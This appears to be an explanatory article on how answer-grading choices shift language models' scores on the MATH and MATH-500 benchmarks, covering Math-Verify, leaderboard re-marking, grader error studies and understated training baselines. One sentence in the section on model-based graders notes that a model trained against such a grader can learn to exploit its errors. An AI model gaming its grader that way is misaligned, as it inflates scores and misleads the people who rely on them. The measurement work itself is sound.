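In the May 2024 version of simple-evals, OpenAI listed scores that other companies had published for their models next to scores from its own reruns. For MATH, the two sets differ by two to four points:

| Model | Published (%) | Rerun (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, no system message | 60.1 | 63.2 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus, LMSYS system message | 60.1 | 63.8 | 3.7 |
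| Llama 3 70B | 50.4 | 52.8 | 2.4 |

(A system message is a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. LMSYS is a project that compares chat models.)

The gains may not come only from a grader that rejects fewer correct answers, because the prompts may have changed too. OpenAI lists the prompts behind the published scores as unknown. With the same grader, Claude 3 Opus scored 0.6 points higher with a different system message, and one version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 72.2% with one message and 73.4% with another. Part of those differences may be chance, since a model can answer the same problem differently on each run.

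The library uses a language model as grader only for MATH. Without a system message, Claude 3 Opus beat its published score on MATH but scored lower than published on the other five benchmarks in the table. That pattern fits a more lenient grader. But Llama 3 70B also beat its published scores on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on the reading test DROP, where no language model grades the answers. The gaps on MATH therefore can't be attributed to grading alone. Isolating the grader's effect would require marking the same outputs with two different graders.

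### What one problem is worth near 100%

OpenAI switched to MATH-500 starting with its o1 model but kept the new scores in the same column as the old ones. GPT-4o's 76.6% and o4-mini-high's 98.2%, the highest MATH score in the table, therefore come from different sets of problems.

At 0.2 points per problem, 98.2% means 491 right answers and 9 wrong ones. The standard error from the choice of 500 problems is

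√(0.982 × 0.018 / 500) ≈ 0.0059,

or about 0.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.2 points either way. So close to 100%, a lopsided interval is more accurate, and Wilson's method gives 96.6% to 99.1%. The scores of o3-high (98.1%), o3-mini-high (97.9%), o3 (97.8%) and o4-mini (97.5%) all fall inside it. Since these models answered the same problems, comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than the interval suggests, but the gap between o4-mini-high and o3 is still only two problems.

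Some of these figures cannot come from a single run on 500 problems, because 98.1% would require 490.5 right answers and 97.5% would require 487.5. OpenAI presumably averaged several runs, which reduces the variation between attempts at the same problem but not the uncertainty from having only 500 problems.

Reruns by other organizations differ by more than these margins. o3 scores 94.6% on Vals AI's *MATH 500* and 99.2% on Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*. Out of 500 answers, Vals AI marked 27 wrong and Artificial Analysis 4, compared with 11 for OpenAI. Vals AI drew its own sample of 500 problems, put one worked example in the prompt and used the strict, rule-based PRM800K grader. Some of the 27 answers it marked wrong may be correct, but it is impossible to tell how many from the scores alone.

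Even a good grader's errors matter when a model misses very few problems. The best version of *MARIO Eval* disagreed with people on 1.41% of answers. A grader with that error rate would misjudge about seven answers on MATH-500, where o4-mini-high missed only nine problems.

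## Re-marked leaderboards and measured grader errors, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the grader behind the MATH scores on its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, after users reported that correct answers were getting no credit. The old grader followed Minerva's method, which lm-evaluation-harness also offers as an option.

### Two MATH tasks with different graders

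lm-evaluation-harness offers MATH in two main forms. The task `hendrycks_math` uses the original rules of 2021, and its documentation refers anyone who wants SymPy checking to the other task, `minerva_math`, which has Minerva's normalization rules and SymPy test. A paper that reports a MATH score "from lm-evaluation-harness" therefore leaves the grader open unless it also names the task.

The two tasks can disagree even when an answer is identical to the reference. The SymPy test in `minerva_math` sends both normalized strings to SymPy's LaTeX parser and marks the answer wrong if either one fails to parse, even if the strings match. Test answer (e), a column vector typed exactly like the reference answer, therefore fails if the installed parser cannot read matrices. Intervals could fail the same way. The first of the four worked examples in the prompt has the answer `[2,5)`, so a model could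 follow that format exactly and still get no credit for a correct interval.

The extraction code has a smaller flaw. It adds "I hope it is correct." to the end of every output, apparently to help models that stop just before that sentence. But the search pattern requires a space before the "I", which the code doesn't add, so the fix works only if the output already ends in a space.

The changelog of `minerva_math` lists two revisions. Version 2.0 (21 February 2025) added a score from Math-Verify, Hugging Face's new grader. Version 3.0 (21 August 2025) began passing the full reference solution and the model's full output to Math-Verify's parser, so Math-Verify scores from the two versions may differ for the same outputs.

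### How Math-Verify works

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* is a Python library, released in January 2025, that grades an answer in three steps:

1. **Extraction.** The library searches the output with a list of patterns, starting with the most specific answer formats and ending with the most general. If a pattern matches several times, the library tries the last match first. It normally keeps the first match that it can convert into a SymPy object.
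2. **Conversion.** It removes units, repairs malformed commands such as `\frac13`, reads `x = 1` as 1 and 10% as 0.1, and parses the result with an extended grammar that covers matrices, sets and intervals.
3. **Comparison.** It first compares the normalized strings and the structure of the expressions, so a + b matches b + a. It compares numbers to a chosen precision and also tests whether their difference simplifies to zero. For finite sets it compares the elements, for intervals the endpoints, and for matrices the shape and then each entry.

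Under these rules, Math-Verify should accept test answers (a), (b), (c) and (e). It should reject the wrong plane in (d) because it keeps the whole equation, while Minerva's rules keep only the zero.

The extraction step requires LaTeX to be inside delimiters, such as dollar signs or a box, but it doesn't require a fixed closing sentence. Hugging Face recommends asking the model for a boxed answer and giving boxes the highest priority during extraction.

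Hugging Face designed its library so that swapping the reference answer and the model's answer can change the verdict. If the reference answer is the inequality 1 < x < 2, the library accepts the interval (1, 2) from the model, but it rejects the inequality when the interval is the reference answer. Otherwise, a model asked to solve an inequality could get credit for copying it from the question. Similarly, a chain of equalities ending in 101 matches a reference answer of 101, but 101 does not match a reference answer of the whole chain.

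Math-Verify's documentation compares three graders on MATH. The lm-evaluation-harness grader gave a score of 8.02%, the one from Alibaba's Qwen team 12.88%, and Math-Verify 13.28%, so the Qwen grader already produced most of the increase over lm-evaluation-harness. The documentation presents the highest score as the most accurate, but a grader can also raise a score by accepting wrong answers. The table omits the model and the number of outputs. If the run covered all 5,000 test problems, Math-Verify accepted 20 more answers in total than the Qwen grader.

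### The leaderboard marked again

For the leaderboard, Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models on the 1,324 Level 5 problems. The old grader had lost answers at each of its stages:

| Stage | Example | Old grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | a perimeter given as `$14 + 7\sqrt{2}$` inches, without the required closing sentence | found nothing | 7√2 + 14 |
| Parsing | `100%` | found nothing | 1 |
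| Comparison | {1} ∪ {1, 4} against {1, 4} | different | equal |

Re-marking with Math-Verify raised the average model's score by 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. Algebra scores rose by 8.27 points and Prealgebra scores by 6.93, and a few models gained nearly 90 points on these subjects. Hugging Face attributes the algebra gains to answers in the form of sets and matrices.

The change in scores varied widely between model families. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. DeepSeek models usually box their answers, but the old grader looked for Minerva's closing sentence, so the old ranking partly measured whether a model copied that sentence. NVIDIA's AceMath models moved to the top of the MATH ranking. Some models moved 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard, although its top four stayed the same.

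Hugging Face does not report checking the newly accepted answers by hand. One of its examples lists 4 as Math-Verify's result for an output containing `\boxed{41}`, though this could be a typing error. Later measurements of Math-Verify found very few false positives, so most of the gain was probably real.

### Reproducing a score

The leaderboard's figures were not easy to reproduce, even with the evaluation code published. In the forum post *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user reported running AceMath-1.5B-Instruct through the latest lm-evaluation-harness and failing to match the leaderboard. The user's seven subject scores work out to 392 correct answers on 1,324 problems, or 29.6%.

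The program's printout labelled the metric `exact_match`, which lm-evaluation-harness has used for both Minerva's SymPy test and Math-Verify, so the printout doesn't show which grader was used. The prompt may also have differed, since the user's command included no option for the model's chat template. The number of worked examples is unclear too, because Hugging Face's description of the task mentions five and the printout lists four.

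GAIR Lab, a research group that maintains a toolkit for evaluating models on mathematics, warns of "variances above 5%" between evaluation frameworks. It doesn't break the figure down by framework or separate the effects of grading from those of prompting.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran a more controlled comparison, switching between two frameworks, lighteval and evalchemy, while keeping the model, hardware, sampling settings and random seeds fixed. On the 2024 AIME, one model scored 26.6% with both, while another scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy. That 4.5-point gap is between one and two of the exam's 30 problems, and the frameworks also differ in their prompts and in the software that runs the model.

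### How many correct answers the rules reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured grader errors directly in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They collected 2,000 model answers to problems from each of four datasets, including MATH, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 such judgements, some from a fifth dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

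The study then tested three rule-based graders on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open-weight model. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, so the false negative rate is one minus recall.

| Grader | Precision, MATH | Recall, MATH | Recall, Skywork-OR1 dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
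| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Math-Verify | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Verl's grader mostly compares strings, while the other two parse LaTeX. For a model with a true accuracy of 94%, a recall of 0.92 gives a score of about 86.5%, and a recall of 0.95 gives about 89.3%. The grader alone therefore changes the result by about 14 problems on MATH-500. Recall is lower on the harder Skywork-OR1 problems, whose answers are more varied. The false negatives included 45° for π/4 and a formula written out in full where the reference answer used the symbol for a binomial coefficient.

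Huang and colleagues also tested language models as graders, both alone and as a second check on answers that Math-Verify had rejected. On MATH:

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 0.999 | 0.951 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B alone | 0.991 | 0.780 |
| Math-Verify, then the same 1.5B model | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 0.997 | 0.996 |

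The 1.5B model alone rejected more than a fifth of the correct answers, because small models can overthink easy comparisons. Used as a second check, general-verifier, a model of the same size trained specifically to check answers, recovered nearly all the answers that the rules had missed. However, a model trained against a model-based grader can learn to exploit the grader's errors.

Another study, *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), looked only at rejected answers. The researchers generated four solutions to each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 problems. They kept the 226,000 boxed answers that Prime Verifier, a rule-based grader, had marked wrong, and counted an answer as a false negative only if two language models both judged it correct. About 87,000 answers, or 38.5%, met this standard. In a manual check of 200 of these, all but one were correct.

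The 38.5% figure is the share of *rejected* answers that were correct, although the abstract describes it as over 38% of all model responses. The false negative rate is the share of all correct answers that the grader rejected. Four solutions to each of 250,000 problems make a million answers, and the grader accepted at most about 774,000 of them. Since it rejected 87,000 correct answers, the false negative rate is at least 87/(87 + 774), or roughly 10%.

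Xu and colleagues sorted the false negatives into seven classes. In the largest, one of the two answers being compared contained ordinary language. The next largest involved formatting, such as missing spaces, followed by notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. The overall rate of wrong rejections doesn't carry over directly to MATH, because the problems come from many sources. For a set of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejections were wrong.

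### When false positives matter

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of grader errors. From one of them they list error rates on MATH-500 for both kinds of grader. A rule-based grader had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Putting these rates into the formula from the first section gives the following scores:

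| True accuracy (%) | Score, rule-based grader (%) | Score, model-based grader (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35.8 | 53.7 |
| 80 | 71.7 | 73.8 |
| 95 | 85.1 | 81.3 |

This model-based grader would raise a weak model's score by almost 14 points and lower a strong model's by about as much, so a true 55-point gap between them would appear to be less than 28 points.

The false positive rate is compatible with the near-perfect precision that Huang and colleagues found, because precision depends on how many wrong answers there are to accept. If 94% of a model's answers are correct, a grader with the error rates above still has a precision of about 97.5%. High precision on a strong model's answers is therefore weak evidence that a grader will be reliable for a weak model. The graders also differ, so 33.6% is not a general rate for language models.

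Gupta and Joshi also report that extraction alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

### How one team chose its grader

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared five graders to find one for training Skywork-OR1, a family of open-weight reasoning models. They first inspected a small sample by hand. They dropped the Qwen2.5 grader because its parser lost information, such as the exponent in a boxed `a^2`, and the PRIME grader because it sometimes stalled.

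They ran the other three on a 7B model's solutions to NuminaMath problems. A version of the original MATH grader and the DeepScaleR project's grader both produced more false positives and false negatives than Math-Verify. The report gives no error rates, so its evidence is weaker than that of Huang and colleagues, who found the Qwen grader about as accurate as Math-Verify. Both findings can be true if few answers in the larger test triggered the exponent bug.

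The team did not simply call Math-Verify on the two answers. Its final procedure was:

1. Take the answer that follows the model's reasoning.
2. Parse it with Math-Verify and turn the result back into a string.
3. Accept it if the string equals the reference answer.
4. Otherwise put the reference answer in a box and run Math-Verify's full comparison.

He and colleagues call the added box crucial, because parsing a reference answer without it can change the expression. They tried Math-Verify versions 0.5.2 and 0.6.0 and found only trivial differences. Two projects that both report using Math-Verify can get different results if only one adds the box.

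### Understated baselines

A grader can also distort the measured benefit of training. When a grader gives credit only for boxed answers and a base model often leaves out the box, training the model to use the box will raise its score even if its mathematics doesn't improve.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised this problem in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. Most of these papers reported scores for models before this training that were well below those in Qwen's own releases or in the reruns by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Possible causes were poor parsing of answers, the prompt, the sampling settings and the limit on output length.

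Their first case was *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. The paper's starting score was about 49%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same base model. The choice of baseline changes the apparent gains considerably:

| What training rewarded | Gain reported (points) | Final score implied (%) | Gain over 64.3% (points) |
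|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 78 | about 14 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 74 | about 9 |
| Random outputs | 21.4 | about 70 | about 6 |
| The right format only | 16.4 | about 65 | about 1 |

With the higher baseline, the gain from rewarding format alone nearly vanishes, which is what we would expect if that training mainly taught the model to present its answers in the expected way. But the last column combines scores from two setups. The setup that gave the base model 64.3% might also have raised the trained models' scores, so the table only casts doubt on the size of the gains. Measuring them would require rerunning the base and trained models with the same prompt and grader.

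*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the *Spurious Rewards* team's response, reports that using meaningless LaTeX placeholder text as the prompt raised the performance of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4%, more than any established prompt they tried. A low baseline may therefore come from the prompt rather than a faulty grader. The result also weakens the idea that this model has one correct baseline.

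Hochlehnert and colleagues reran several models before and after training under one setup, and the results varied. Oat-Zero, which starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 79.4% on MATH-500 against 64.3% for the base model, so it still showed a gain. Open-RS1 scored 85.1% against 84.9% for the model it started from, a difference well within the variation between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using graders that test whether expressions are equivalent and releasing model outputs as well as code, which would let other researchers mark the same answers again.

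### Audits of 2026

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested graders on answers constructed so that their correctness was known in advance, which avoids the mistakes that people and language models make when labelling answers. Xin applied 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers from MATH, other datasets and a synthetic set. A grader makes a false negative error if it rejects an answer after a change that preserves its meaning, such as adding a full stop, and a false positive error if it accepts one after a change that alters its meaning, such as adding one to a number. Four graders produced 307,420 verdicts.

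| Grader | Equivalent answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| String rules from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2 |
| Text, then numbers, then SymPy | 87.3 |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 79.9 |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression extraction | 53.8 |

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. With LaTeX extraction, whitespace and punctuation, such as line breaks and trailing full stops, caused 93.0% of the failures. The SymPy grader never rejected an equivalent answer it could process, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers.

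That SymPy grader also accepted some wrong answers, because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It rejects 1,001 when the correct answer is 1,000, but accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, while the other three graders accepted none of these.

These percentages do not measure the error in a MATH score. Models do not add stray full stops and line breaks as often as the test does, and Xin gives no estimate for real outputs. The study also tests LaTeX and plain-expression extraction separately. It calls LaTeX the library's default, but Hugging Face says the default combines the two. The low figures for Math-Verify therefore apply to restricted settings and don't contradict the recall of 0.95 on real MATH answers.

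*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports a manual audit of MATH-500 answers in which Math-Verify failed to match `\dfrac{1}{4}` with `\frac{1}{4}`, a difference that the 2021 rules already removed. Settings may also explain this failure, since missing LaTeX delimiters could cause it. Both Math-Verify and the audit's second grader rejected `C` when the reference answer was `\text{(C)}`.

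Xin writes that papers almost never report how they configured their grader, and recommends that they give its name, version, extraction settings and the version of the parsing software. Reporting in 2026 is uneven, but at least one paper goes further. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) identifies its grader as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gives the numerical precision, reasoning effort, temperature, random seed and output limit.

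The same paper tests that grader on 114 constructed MATH-500 cases. The grader judged 113 correctly, and its one error was accepting an empty answer. It accepted all 48 correct answers in the test, though its false negative rate could still be as high as about 6%. Only 14 of the 48 used a different notation from the reference answer, so the test is better evidence of how the grader handles obvious matches than of how it handles the equivalent forms that cause most disputes.
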